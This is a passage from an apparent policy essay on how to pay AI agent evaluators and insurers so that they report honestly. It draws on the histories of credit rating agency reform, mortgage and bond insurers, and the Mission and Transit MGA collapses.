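If independent testers repeat one evaluation in five, and always notice when the evaluator has been lenient, the penalty has to satisfy

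0.2 × penalty > $48,000

The penalty must therefore exceed $240,000. That may be several times the evaluator's fee, so the evaluator might have to put down a deposit. Repeating every evaluation would reduce the necessary penalty to $48,000, but testing would cost much more.

If someone else assigned the evaluator, the developer could not punish a strict report by dropping the evaluator, so a far smaller penalty would be enough to keep the evaluator honest. In Gujarat, the gap between the highest and lowest pay was only $350 per audit. Auditors there did not need a bonus large enough to offset lost clients, because an honest report would not lose them any assigned work.

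Loss-linked revenue has to offset the same $48,000. An evaluator that gives up 20 cents for each dollar of insured loss would need to expect more than $240,000 in extra insured losses before honest reporting became more profitable. A contract can set the penalty for an inaccurate report, or the number of checks, at whatever level is needed. It can also raise the evaluator's share of insured losses, but it can't raise the amount of harm that becomes insured losses.

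### Backchecks compared with insured losses

A backcheck tests the evaluator's report directly. If the evaluator says an agent leaked data in 1% of attacks and a second team finds 15%, someone can ask why within weeks. Insured losses are a much less direct test, because the agent has to fail, somebody has to notice and file a claim, and the policy has to cover the harm.

Backchecks can also distinguish a careful evaluator from a careless one with less evidence than insurance claims require. Suppose a second team would find a serious missed fault in 5% of a careful evaluator's reports and 30% of a careless one's. After ten backchecks, the team would have an 85% chance of finding such faults in at least two of the careless evaluator's reports, compared with 9% for the careful one. In the earlier example of 25 insurance policies, a careless evaluator had a 36% chance of getting through the year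 without a single claim.

AI agents are easier to recheck than factories in one way. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the agent that the evaluator tested. A second team would still need to repeat each test many times, since an agent may respond differently to the same request.

Deciding what counts as accurate is the harder problem. Gujarat's auditors and checkers measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, but two honest red teams may find different faults because one has better ideas. If evaluators earn more by matching the second team, they may stick to familiar attacks. Penalizing them only for missing serious faults that the second team can reproduce would partly avoid this, but it would not reveal faults that both teams missed.

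The second team also needs to be independent. Gujarat's checkers came from colleges that could not compete for the audits they checked. Even so, Duflo and colleagues warn that checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. AI testing firms that hope to work for the same developers would have more reason to go easy on each other.

Insured losses can reveal problems that neither team thought to test. If an airline's AI agent starts inventing a baggage rule that no test plan covers, people may first learn of it from an insurance claim. Unlike pay based on accuracy, pay tied to insured losses gives the evaluator a reason to look beyond the agreed tests. But that reason is weak if the developer can still replace a strict evaluator.

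## What the reforms after the financial crisis changed

After 2008, legislators and scholars suggested many ways to make credit ratings more honest. Some wanted agencies to pay damages for bad ratings, some wanted to stop issuers from choosing their own agency, and others wanted regulators to stop relying on ratings. A few proposed tying an agency's income to how its ratings turned out, which is close to what AIUC proposes for AI evaluators.

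Governments acted on some of these ideas but not the last, and issuers still pay for most ratings. Hamilton's *SEC report on credit rating agencies* (2011) says that seven of the ten agencies registered with the SEC, including the three largest, relied mainly on issuers' fees, and that two of the remaining three were moving toward doing the same. The three largest receive 91% of the industry's revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*.

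### Liability that agencies could refuse

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed in response to the crisis, made it easier to sue rating agencies. Investors can bring a claim if an agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a bond properly or to get the important facts verified.

Coffee (2011), who wrote the first draft of the Senate's liability provision, argues in *Ratings Reform* against going further and making agencies liable for mere carelessness. A single case could bankrupt an agency, and the threat might stop agencies from rating the risky products that investors most need help with. An auditor's mistake usually affects one company's accounts, but a mistake in an agency's model can inflate hundreds of ratings at once. Coffee therefore thinks the law should cap damages and aim to deter agencies rather than compensate investors, whom they could never repay anyway.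 An AI evaluator has a similar problem, since a gap in its standard tests would affect every agent it certifies.

Insurance would not solve this for rating agencies. Rhee (2014), in *On Duopoly and Compensation Games in the Credit Rating Industry*, notes that an agency typically earns 0.04% to 0.05% of a corporate bond's value, while insuring the bond against default costs far more. On a $500 million bond, the fee would be about $225,000, while insurance at 1% a year would cost $5 million annually.

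Dodd-Frank also tried to expose rating agencies to stricter liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue experts, such as auditors, for false statements in the documents a company files to sell securities. The SEC had exempted rating agencies, and Dodd-Frank removed the exemption. But the law applies only to experts who agree in writing to be named, and Moody's and other agencies refused.

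This caused an immediate problem, because SEC rules required the prospectuses for many asset-backed bonds to include their ratings. Without the agencies' consent, issuers could not include the ratings and so could not legally sell the bonds. In July 2010 SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not enforce the requirement, and in November they extended the promise indefinitely. The International Institute of Law and Finance, a non-profit, has since petitioned the SEC to clarify that agencies are subject to Section 11.

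The agencies won because the bond market needed their ratings. A government that imposed heavy liability on AI evaluators could face the same refusal if buyers or regulators had come to depend on their certificates. AIUC has no reason to refuse because it accepted its exposure to losses voluntarily, but that exposure is limited to the amount it chose.

Higher legal risk did change the ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings after the Act, but not more accurate ones. Agencies wrongly warned of default more often, and their downgrades gave investors less information. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P therefore had more reputation to protect.

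The study measures the response to the whole Act, at a time when agencies also faced intense public criticism, so it cannot isolate the effect of liability. But it shows that an evaluator under threat may protect itself by giving more pessimistic assessments, which is easier than doing better research. An AI evaluator with too much at stake might likewise fail good agents, or certify only simple ones.

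### Taking the choice away from issuers

Senator Al Franken proposed a more direct remedy for rating shopping. A board under the SEC would choose the agency that gave each structured product, such as a CDO, its first rating. It could choose by lottery or rotation. The issuer would still pay the agency, with a limit on the fee, and could hire a second agency of its choice.

The Senate approved the amendment by a large majority, but the final law only required the SEC to study it. The SEC then had to create such a system only if it judged one "necessary or appropriate", so it could avoid acting by never making that judgement.

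Coffee worried that agencies guaranteed work by a board would behave like "tenured academics, placidly enjoying the quiet life". The board could reward accuracy by giving the best agencies more work, but he thought building a reliable track record might take a decade, which would shut out newcomers. The big agencies might also ignore the board and sell only second ratings, leaving the assigned ratings to firms investors had never heard of. Rhee objected that the board would decide each agency's market share.

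Coffee suggested that the board poll large investors and hire the agency most of them preferred, at the issuer's expense. Some investors want inflated ratings, but he expected the careful ones to outnumber them. AI buyers could do something similar. If a group of airlines chose the evaluator and the developer paid, no airline would have to wait for another to buy the test.

The SEC's study drew 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. GAO's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, found that several letters supported the Franken plan but slightly more opposed any new payment model. Opponents said a new system would be expensive and replace one set of conflicts of interest with another. GAO also identified seven alternative payment models, none of which had been implemented. Some of their inventors saw little point in developing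 them further because regulators seemed unlikely to be interested.

In December 2012 the SEC's staff sent Congress a report that, according to the law firm Orrick, discussed assigning rating agencies, encouraging more unsolicited ratings and paying agencies differently, and recommended a roundtable. The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* in May 2013 but never created the board.

The SEC's milder response to ratings shopping was to encourage unsolicited ratings. Since 2009, an amendment to its Rule 17g-5 has required an agency hired to rate a structured product to give other registered agencies access to the information it received from the issuer, so that they can publish their own ratings. A rival that spotted an inflated rating could embarrass the agency that gave it. But the rival gets no fee for this work and may want the same bank's business later. For AI, an equal-access rule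 would let a second evaluator test the same agent the first one passed, though somebody would still have to pay the second evaluator.

Two other rules are relevant to how AIUC works. The SEC bars an agency from rating a bond whose structure it advised on, and bars analysts from discussing fees for bonds they help to rate. The EU has a similar ban on consulting. A consulting ban for AI evaluators would stop them from spending months helping a developer prepare and then certifying the result.

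The SEC (2014) adopted rules that also require issuers and underwriters of asset-backed securities to publish the findings of any outside report they obtain on the underlying assets, so a bank cannot hide an unfavourable one. If AI developers had to publish every evaluation they bought, a buyer could see that an agent had failed twice before it passed.

The EU tried to limit long relationships between issuers and rating agencies. The European Commission first proposed requiring most companies to change agencies periodically. The regulation that the EU adopted in 2013 requires this only for re-securitisations, which are bonds backed by other securitised debt, as many CDOs were. The crisis had nearly destroyed the market for these bonds by then. An agency can rate new re-securitisations backed by the same originator's assets for four years before it has to take a break. The regulation also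 lets investors claim damages if an agency broke certain rules deliberately or through gross negligence and this affected a rating they reasonably relied on.

### Needing ratings less

Dodd-Frank required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. Banks have less reason to want inflated ratings if an AAA rating no longer lowers the capital they must hold against a bond. Lucas reports that bank regulators have stopped using ratings. But finding substitutes took time. According to Lizarraga (2023), then an SEC commissioner, the SEC did not replace the references to ratings in one of its trading rules with a standard based on credit risk models until June 2023, thirteen years after the Act.

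US insurance regulators had already found a substitute for credit ratings on mortgage securities. Insurers held many such bonds whose ratings had collapsed, and low ratings required them to hold much more capital. In 2009 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses on each home-loan security. It later hired another investment firm, BlackRock, to do the same for commercial mortgage securities. Issuers neither chose nor paid these firms, which removed the usual reason to inflate ratings.

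But the NAIC also changed how the evaluation affected capital, by comparing the repayment the model predicted with the bond's value in the insurer's accounts. Suppose an insurer bought a bond for $100 and has since written it down to $60. If the model predicts the bond will repay $62, the insurer expects no further loss, so the bond can go into the safest category even if a rating agency considers it junk. Yet a bond that has already lost 40% of its value may easily lose more if house prices fall again, and the insurer holds very little capital against that loss.

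Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) found in *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* that the reform in effect removed the capital buffer against unexpected losses on mortgage securities. Insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded bonds, especially if they were short of capital. They also crowded out other buyers of new, riskier mortgage securities. Hanley and Nikolova (2021) likewise found in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* that the reform lowered insurers' capital requirements.

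Regulators had a good case for some relief, because forcing many insurers to sell the same bonds in a crisis can drive prices down further. But the episode shows that an independent evaluator does not guarantee a high standard. PIMCO and BlackRock could estimate losses honestly while the NAIC's formula classified a risky bond as safe. An AI evaluator could accurately report that an agent leaks data in 3% of attacks, and a lenient standard could still let the agent pass.

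### Returning fees for bad ratings

The economist Charles Calomiris thought most reformers had blamed the wrong people. In *The Debasement of Ratings* (2009), he argues that the fund managers who bought the bonds wanted inflated ratings. They were investing other people's money and earned fees on how much they invested. An AAA rating let them buy riskier bonds and gave them an excuse if the bonds failed. When one agency lost a deal for being too strict and warned a large investor not to buy it, the investor replied, "we have to put our money to work".

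He also points to 411 commercial mortgage deals in which Fitch and Moody's both rated the top tranche. Fitch alone rated 25% of the lower tranches and Moody's alone rated 7%, which suggests that issuers often dropped Moody's, the stricter agency. They could do this profitably only if buyers did not insist on a Moody's rating.

Who paid for ratings made some difference, though Calomiris concludes that it made none. S&P's grades rose when it began charging issuers, and investors demanded slightly more interest on CDOs that lacked a rating from one of the two main agencies. But he is right that making buyers pay would not help if they want lenient ratings. A purchasing manager who wants an AI certificate only to have one on file is in much the same position as the fund managers Calomiris describes.

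His remedy was to make inflated ratings unprofitable, no matter who wanted them. Each letter grade would stand for a numerical estimate of the chance of default and the share of their money that investors would then lose. This would have exposed a large inconsistency. By Moody's own figures for 2005, corporate bonds rated Baa had a 2% chance of default over five years, while CDO tranches with the same grade had a 20% chance.

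Regulators would then compare the estimates with what happened. If an agency's ratings of one type of bond stayed too high for long enough to rule out an honest mistake, it would have to return the fees it had earned on those ratings. It would set aside some of its fees in advance to make sure it could pay. The penalty could instead be the loss of its official status for several months.

Ruling out bad luck is hard when failures are rare. Suppose an AI evaluator has 50 insured developers, each with a 2% chance of a claim in a year if the evaluator tests carefully and 4% if it doesn't. Over four years, a careful evaluator can expect four claims and a careless one eight. For the penalty to fall on a careful evaluator no more than 1% of the time, it can apply only after ten or more claims. A careless evaluator would have that many about 28% of the time.

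A rating agency has far more cases to judge, but bonds tend to fail together, so a collapse in house prices could make an honest agency look dishonest, and a boom could hide years of inflated ratings.

Coffee had other objections to taking back fees. If the money went to the issuer, the company that benefited from the inflated rating would also get a refund. (Calomiris's version avoids this if the money goes to the regulator as a fine.) Investors would want their losses repaid, which would far exceed the fee. Holding fees until a bond matured would leave agencies short of cash. Taking back analysts' bonuses might punish people whose bosses had pressured them. An analyst who fears losing a job this year also will not worry much about losing a bonus several years from now.

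The plan also needs ratings with a common meaning. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to study standardising credit ratings, but SEC staff recommended taking no action, according to *SEC Staff Recommends SEC Take No Action*. The staff preferred to work on rules that would make rating agencies disclose more about their methods and results.

### Disclose or give back the profit

Hunt's 2009 article *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* concentrates on new kinds of bonds. An agency has no reputation for rating a product it has never rated before, so it has little to lose by rating it badly. Even if a failure damages its reputation for other products, the new market may be large enough to make up for that. Investors may still rely on the ratings, because ratings of new products are good enough on average.

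Hunt proposed letting an agency say, when it published a rating, that it did not know how to rate the new product well. If it kept quiet, and the product's performance later showed that the ratings were poor, it would have to give up its profit on them.

Hunt's rule would give an agency a reason to admit ignorance, which is valuable when a product is new. Fund managers would also find it harder to blame a bad rating, since they could hardly claim to have trusted one that came with a warning. AI agents are new too. A certifier might be able to test for data leaks but have no good test for a new way in which agents cooperate with one another. Under Hunt's rule, it could say so on the certificate or risk its profit by staying silent.

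The penalty is mild, however. An agency that gives up its profit is no worse off than if it had never rated the product, and it keeps the profit whenever nobody can prove the ratings were bad. It is also difficult to decide how bad ratings must be to trigger the penalty if the agency promises only that AAA bonds are safer than AA bonds and never gives a default rate.

### Paying agencies in the bonds they rate

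Listokin and Taibleson (2010), in *If You Misrate, Then You Lose*, suggested paying a rating agency with some of the debt it rates. Suppose the agency receives its $500,000 fee in bonds, valued at their selling price. If an inflated rating makes bonds worth $90 sell for $100, the fee is worth only $450,000.

The agency could avoid the loss by selling the bonds before anyone noticed or, unless the law prohibited this, by betting against them elsewhere. If the law made it keep the bonds, it would run short of cash. Rhee points out that Moody's had operating expenses of $1.65 billion in 2012, most of which it had to pay in cash. Coffee adds that the agency would end up with small, awkward holdings in thousands of different bonds and might legally become an investment company.

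Rhee feared that the agency might rate bonds too low instead. A low rating reduces a bond's price, so the same $500,000 fee buys more bonds. If the bonds sell for 10% less than they are worth, the agency receives bonds worth about $556,000. The risk of losing the issuer as a customer would discourage low ratings, but the two pressures might not balance.

Which bonds the agency gets also matters. If it held only the senior tranche, the lower tranches would shield it from the first losses, much as a large deductible on an AI insurance policy shields the evaluator from small failures.

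An evaluator that earns a share of insurance profit avoids some of these problems. It cannot easily sell its future commission, and it still receives cash for its certification work. But that cash also gives it a reason to pass an agent.

### A contest between agencies

Rhee proposed letting issuers keep paying for ratings but making the three big agencies compete for a prize. Each agency would put a fixed share of its revenue, such as 5%, into a pool. Every few years a regulator would compare the agencies' ratings with what had happened to the bonds, and the most accurate agency would win the pool.

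The agencies differ in size, so Rhee borrowed a rule from poker. All three compete for a main pot, to which each contributes as much as the smallest agency can. The two larger agencies also compete for a side pot. The second largest puts in the rest of its money, and the largest only has to match that amount.

By Rhee's revenue figures, 5% of revenue is about $102 million for S&P, $98 million for Moody's and $34 million for Fitch. S&P would contribute only $98 million, to match Moody's. The main pot would be about $102 million and the side pot about $128 million. If Moody's did best, it would take both pots, or about $230 million. If Fitch did best, it would take the main pot, and the better of the other two would take the side pot. That agency would have a net gain of about $30 million even though Fitch had beaten it.

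A contest has one clear advantage over Calomiris's plan. Because a housing crash affects all three agencies, the regulator only has to decide which did best, not how many defaults were bad luck. But one agency wins even if all three did badly, so in 2007 the prize would have gone to whichever had inflated its ratings least.

Rhee also counts ratings that are too low as errors, so an agency couldn't win by rating everything low. He doubts that the agencies would collude by taking turns to win, since each would have to coordinate thousands of decisions by more than a thousand analysts. He accepts that the measurement would be imperfect, but argues that the errors would average out and that an agency would still work harder to win by a clear margin.

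In a shorter version of the article, *Incentivizing Credit Rating Agencies under the Issuer Pay Model* (2014), Rhee considers whether an agency might avoid difficult bonds to improve its score. He thinks not, because the agency would give up 95% of the revenue from a profitable business to improve its chance of winning the other 5%. The same reasoning weakens his proposal, because an agency that won't give up difficult bonds to win the prize may not give up customers who want inflated ratings either.

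In *Let's Help the Credit Rating Agencies Get It Right*, Gannon (2012) instead proposes a tax deduction for agencies that gave low ratings to debt that later defaulted. This rewards caution directly, unlike loss-linked revenue. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, an agency that can lie must also earn something from low ratings. The reward would be harder to arrange for AI evaluators, because a developer may never release an agent that fails the test, and then nobody would learn whether the evaluator was right.

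### How much each proposal puts at stake

A hypothetical deal helps compare these proposals. An agency earns $500,000 for rating $1 billion of bonds, and the work costs it $250,000. An honest rating would lose the deal. An inflated one makes the bonds sell for $1 billion when they are worth $900 million, so investors lose $100 million. The chance of detection is assumed to be 28%, as in the insurance example, and reputation is assumed to have no effect.

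| What happens to the agency's pay | Expected profit from inflating the rating | Inflation stops paying if |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $250,000 | Never |
| It returns the fee on detection (Calomiris) | $110,000 | The chance of detection exceeds 50% |
| It returns the profit on detection (Hunt) | $180,000 | Never, though certain detection would reduce the profit to zero |
| It receives the fee in bonds (Listokin and Taibleson) | $200,000 | The bonds are worth less than half their selling price |
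| It puts 5% of the fee into a contest (Rhee) | $225,000, minus the harm to its chance of winning | That chance falls by about 0.1 percentage points |
| It bears a fifth of investors' losses | A loss of $19.75 million | Investors lose more than $1.25 million |

The 0.1 percentage point figure for Rhee's contest assumes that Moody's or S&P could win the full $230 million. One inflated deal among thousands might not change an agency's chance of winning by that much. And if the agency lost 1,000 such deals by being honest, it would give up $225 million of profit, so even a guaranteed win would barely make up for the loss.

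Having to pay a share of the losses is by far the strongest incentive, but no rating agency could afford to lose $20 million over a $500,000 fee. AI insurance makes such a share more practical because each policy has a limit. On a policy with a $1 million limit, an evaluator's one-fifth share could not exceed $200,000. But an evaluator whose profit commission cannot fall below zero always keeps its certification fee, whereas an agency under Calomiris's plan would have to return its fee.

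No regulator has adopted any of these proposals. Rhee considered politics a bigger obstacle than collusion or measurement. The agencies would object to risking their revenue, issuers like high ratings because they make borrowing cheaper, and some investors like the freedom that inflated ratings give them.

Hunt mentioned private contracts as another way to implement his rule, and AIUC's agreements with insurers are contracts of this general kind. An evaluator and an insurer can agree to share losses without waiting for a law. But developers, airlines and passengers take no part in that negotiation, and the two firms will set the evaluator's share to suit themselves.

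## Insurers and lenders that had money at stake and still lowered standards

Rating agencies left the losses on bad bonds to investors, so their record doesn't show how they would have behaved with their own money at risk. In the same boom, mortgage insurers had to pay when borrowers defaulted, and bond insurers guaranteed many of the securities that the agencies had overrated. Both still lowered their standards. Some investors and lenders who kept a share of the loans they approved were more careful.

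### Mortgage insurers in the housing boom

Americans who borrow more than 80% of the price of a home often have to buy private mortgage insurance. If the borrower defaults, the insurer takes the first loss, usually up to 20% or 30% of the loan. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders and had implicit government backing, could not buy such a loan without this insurance or similar protection. The rule was meant to bring in someone with private money at stake, and the insurers advertised themselves as a "second set of eyes".

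*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Bhutta and Keys, 2018) studied the eight firms that sold private mortgage insurance. The firms refused more than 10% of applications in 1996 but less than 3% by the mid-2000s. They increasingly let lenders approve the insurance for them, and one executive described a goal of answering within two or three minutes. From 2000 until January 2007, MGIC, one of the largest firms, automatically insured any loan that Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software approved. More than a quarter of the loans it insured from 2005 to 2007 were accepted this way even though they fell outside its published guidelines, which had stayed in place.

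In 2007, with house prices already falling in many places, the insurers' new policies on home purchases rose by nearly 50%. Policies for borrowers with low credit scores and down payments of 5% or less nearly doubled. Growth was fastest in the cities that the industry's own risk index had rated most likely to see prices fall, and the index proved quite accurate. Yet premiums had barely changed since 1996 and did not depend on where a house was. Kahn and Kay (2020), in *The Impact of Credit Risk Mispricing on Mortgage Lending*, also found that insurers had charged too little for the risk.

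The losses came quickly, and in 2008 they were more than twice the industry's premiums. Three of the eight firms failed and could not pay all their claims, and the industry's stock market value fell by more than 90%. The survivors avoided paying many claims by cancelling policies on loans that they said broke their rules. By October 2010 the seven largest firms had cancelled coverage on about a quarter of claims, worth $6 billion. Lenders complained that the insurers' rules were unclear, and that insurers kept collecting premiums on loans with the same defects as long as the borrowers kept paying.

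An AI insurer could likewise refuse claims on the grounds that the policy was invalid, instead of testing agents beforehand. This would save the insurer money, because it would have to investigate only the agents that fail, but it would not help a passenger whose passport details had leaked.

### Why paying for losses was not enough

The mortgage insurers were carriers, unlike MGAs with a fifth of the profit at stake. The insurers owed every dollar of loss up to the policy limit, though they could pay only as much as they had.

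In a simple model that Bhutta and Keys use, the housing market either holds up or collapses. In a collapse, which has probability p, every loan fails. An insurer in a competitive market just breaks even, so

(1 − p) × premiums = p × (the amount insured or the insurer's capital, whichever is smaller)

Suppose an insurer has promised to cover $25 million of losses and the chance of a collapse is 10%. If it has enough capital to keep its promise, it must charge about $2.8 million to break even. If it has only $2.5 million in capital, it can charge $278,000, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. The industry had about the same ratio in 2006, with one dollar of capital for every ten dollars of risk, and most states allowed one dollar for every 25.

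The weaker insurer therefore wins business from the stronger one unless somebody cares whether it can pay claims. Borrowers paid the premiums, but lenders chose the insurer, mostly on price and speed. Because lenders sold the loans, they had little to lose if the insurer failed. About 60% of lenders divided their business among six or seven insurers, so they could easily move business away from a strict one. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac depended on the insurers, but investors thought the government would back both companies and did not press them to check whether the insurers could pay.

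The insurers weakened themselves further during the boom. States wanted them to put half their premiums into reserves, but Bhutta and Keys estimate that they put in only about 18%. MGIC also raised its dividend from 2.5 cents a share in 2003 to 25 cents in 2006, which left less money to pay claims.

Another possible explanation is that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought the loans behind about 90% of the growth in 2007, pushed the insurers to relax their standards. But refusals had also fallen for loans too large for either company to buy, and the large loans insured in 2007 went bad at similar rates. The insurers might also have been desperate, writing new policies to cover losses on old ones. That fits late 2007 better than the start of the expansion, about six months before their share prices collapsed.

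Honest error is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Bhutta and Keys think it unlikely that every firm's managers were incompetent at once, especially after the industry had published its own warnings. But the firms never published forecasts of how many claims a fall in prices would bring, and they may have expected the fall but badly underestimated the damage. Thin capital explains why an insurer would risk a loss, but a firm that expected to lose 90% of its value would probably have stopped.

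Bad insurance was arguably worse than none, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not have bought most of these loans without it. The published version of the study, *Moral Hazard during the Housing Boom* (Bhutta and Keys, 2022), concludes that the insurers helped extend the mortgage boom into 2007. A certificate backed by insurance could similarly lead airlines to accept a risky AI agent that they would otherwise have refused.

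### Bond insurers and losses that nobody expected

Bond insurers such as Ambac and MBIA began by guaranteeing the debts of American cities and states. If a city missed a payment, the insurer made it instead. Cities rarely defaulted, so the firms could guarantee large sums with little capital. By the end of 2007, Ambac and MBIA together guaranteed more than $1 trillion of debt, and each had only two or three cents to pay claims for every dollar it guaranteed.

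Bond insurers aimed to insure only debts on which they expected no losses. When they moved into mortgage securities and CDOs, they mostly guaranteed the safest tranches. These guarantees looked as safe as their earlier ones on municipal bonds, but a nationwide fall in house prices could hit all the mortgage guarantees together, whereas a city's default usually has local causes.

Ambac lost more than $3 billion in the last quarter of 2007. In June 2008 Moody's and S&P took away both firms' AAA ratings, which made their guarantees far less valuable. Some banks settled for a fraction of what a bond insurer had promised. Merrill Lynch, for example, gave up guarantees on $3.7 billion of CDOs for $500 million from XL Capital Assurance, a smaller rival. Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

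A larger share of the losses might not have made these insurers more careful. Suppose an insurer earns $500,000 a year for guaranteeing a tranche and believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $100 million on it. It expects to lose $10,000 a year, so the guarantee looks very profitable. If the true chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is $2 million a year, four times the premium. But because the insurer relies on its own estimate, it would still accept the business if it had ten times as much to lose.

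The rating agencies' mistakes made this worse. The agencies also rated the bond insurers, and they required less capital for guaranteeing a highly rated security than for guaranteeing a risky one. The insurers' judgment of a CDO therefore relied heavily on the agencies' rating of it, and an overrated CDO looked both safe and cheap to insure.

One bond insurer, Assured Guaranty, largely stayed out of CDOs built from mortgage securities, survived the crisis and bought a large rival in 2009. It had the same kind of contract and much the same competition as the insurers that backed these CDOs, so its choice must have come partly from how it judged the risk.

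Evidence also suggests that people who worked in mortgage finance believed the housing boom would last. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the homes that 400 managers in the field bought and sold for themselves. The managers did no better than comparison groups at avoiding the crash, and some bought more property as prices rose. If they had expected a collapse, they would probably have sold.

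AI insurers could also wrongly assume that a fault in one model would affect only a few customers. Many agents run on models from the same few developers, so one fault could affect many customers at once. If a carrier, its evaluator and its reinsurers all made the same mistake, none would see a reason to object, even with a lot of money at stake.

### The agents who brought down Mission and Transit

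AIUC's role as a managing general agent (MGA) has a worrying precedent. In the 1980s two American insurers, Mission Insurance and Transit Casualty, let MGAs write policies on their behalf, and both collapsed. GAO called the collapses the largest and most expensive failures in the history of insurance regulation.

The MGAs earned commission on what they sold, while the carriers and their reinsurers bore the losses. After the collapse, policyholders also lost money when the carriers could not pay their claims. "Failed Promises", a congressional report of February 1990 on these and other collapses, blamed insurers for giving MGAs too much authority, charging too little and setting aside too little for claims. A speaker in the Nebraska Legislature (1990) cited the report in support of a state law, saying that MGAs had a conflict of interest because their pay depended on how much business they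 wrote.

GAO's *Property and Casualty Insurance* (1989) found that neither carrier had made sure its MGAs acted in its interest. Both wanted to grow quickly and had moved into kinds of insurance they did not know well. They had passed on much of the risk to reinsurers, but many of those were short of money or refused to pay for policies the MGAs had written carelessly. State examiners visited only every three to five years.

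The problem was hard to see because many of Transit's policies covered harms, such as those from asbestos and pollution, that can take decades to produce a claim. In Insurance Journal's *Transit Casualty Co.’s “Titanic” Insolvency Teaches Many Lessons* (2001), one lawyer said the company had covered "every waste dump in the United States". An MGA could collect commission on such a policy every year while the policy appeared profitable.

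MGAs were only part of the problem. Insurers had cut prices to win business in the early 1980s, and the Los Angeles Times' *Insurance Insolvencies Soaring; Early ‘80s Price-Slashing Spree Blamed* reported 95 failures since 1983, compared with about four a year before that. Many of these companies presumably failed without an MGA's involvement. GAO also found ten of the eleven features it linked to the collapse of Mission and Transit at all 26 failed savings banks it had studied, but it warned that such small samples could not support general conclusions about either industry.

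### Making MGAs wait for their profit

The NAIC responded with a model law on MGAs, a template for states to adopt. One clause covers MGAs that share in profits before the final cost of claims is known. Under the version in the *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, the carrier must verify those profits and wait before paying them. The wait is one year after the profit is earned for property insurance and five years for casualty insurance, which includes most liability cover.

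But this delay applies only if the MGA can influence the profit figure, for example by deciding how much to reserve for future claims or controlling claim payments. An MGA that reserves too little can make a bad year look good. If the carrier handles all the claims and calculates the profit itself, the clause doesn't require a delay, even though liability claims may arrive years later. The clause also doesn't delay the base commission.

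Suppose an AI evaluator earns a $28,000 profit commission in a year without claims, as in the earlier example, and a $300,000 claim arrives three years later. If the carrier has already paid the commission, it may have to ask for the money back, but if it waits five years to pay, it can subtract the loss first.

The delay also makes the profit commission less valuable. Discounted at 8% a year, the commission is worth about $18,500 today, while the evaluator receives the $30,000 base commission and the $100,000 certification fee immediately. So waiting makes the signal more accurate but gives it less weight in the evaluator's decision.

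The law also limits how much an MGA can sell. The Maryland Insurance Administration checks that each MGA's contract states the maximum premium it may write in a year, the kinds of risk it may accept, the highest limits it may offer and the exclusions that apply. These rules don't rely on the MGA's incentives, and they could stop it from writing large amounts of bad business for a carrier. They would be less useful against an evaluator that gave good scores to bad AI agents, because every policy would appear to follow the guidelines.

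### Life insurers that pay for generous ratings

Life insurers invest their customers' premiums, mostly in bonds, and lose money if the bonds default. An insurer that pays for a rating can still prefer a generous one to an accurate one, because a higher rating lets it hold less capital against the bond. This saves the insurer money even if the rating misleads nobody.

Under the current rules, an insurer must hold about $6 million of capital against a $100 million bond rated BB−, before adjustments for the rest of its business. At BB+, two notches higher, it would need about $3.2 million. If each dollar of capital costs ten cents a year, the higher rating saves the insurer roughly $287,000 a year, even though the bond is no safer and the insurer may know it.

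After the crisis, the NAIC hired PIMCO and BlackRock to assess mortgage securities, but it continued to accept agencies' ratings of most other bonds. Some of these are private letter ratings, which the agency discloses only to whoever paid for them and a few others. Drexler and Polacek (2026) estimate in *Market Knows Best* that US life insurers' holdings of bonds with such ratings grew about tenfold after 2017, to $478 billion in 2025.

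The growth followed a change in the capital rules. Until 2021 the rules had only six risk categories, so a AAA bond and an A− bond needed the same capital. Insurers could earn more by buying the riskiest bonds in each category. The NAIC then introduced 20 categories, which raised capital requirements much more for some insurers than for others. If insurers used private ratings only to protect confidential information, as some of them say, the new rules should not have affected which insurers used those ratings most.

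*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the insurers hit hardest by the reform bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were already short of capital. Among bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter, a private rating reduced the capital an insurer needed by about $1.9 million on a $100 million bond. The reform appeared to move the most affected insurers into safer bonds, but about half of that improvement disappeared after the researchers corrected for the inflated ratings.

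In Drexler and Polacek's data, privately rated investment-grade bonds also defaulted more often, at 0.43% a year compared with 0.09% for publicly rated ones. The gap was equivalent to about three rating notches among the safer-rated half of all bonds, but private and public ratings performed about equally well among the riskier half.

The insurers recognized the extra risk and demanded about 1.26 percentage points more interest on privately rated bonds than on publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Part of that extra interest compensated them for holding bonds that would be hard to sell, but once Drexler and Polacek controlled for the interest rate, private ratings no longer predicted extra defaults. The insurers had money at stake and seem to have priced the risk correctly, but they had no reason to want the rating to reflect it.

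Other evidence points the same way. According to The Royal Gazette, a 2026 Columbia Business School study found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, though fewer than 1% did so. KBRA's *Private Credit* (2026) disputes the study's reading of the evidence, but KBRA is a rating agency defending its own line of business. The paper also notes that the study found fewer downgrades among privately rated bonds. One would expect more losses and fewer downgrades if agencies were slow to admit mistakes.

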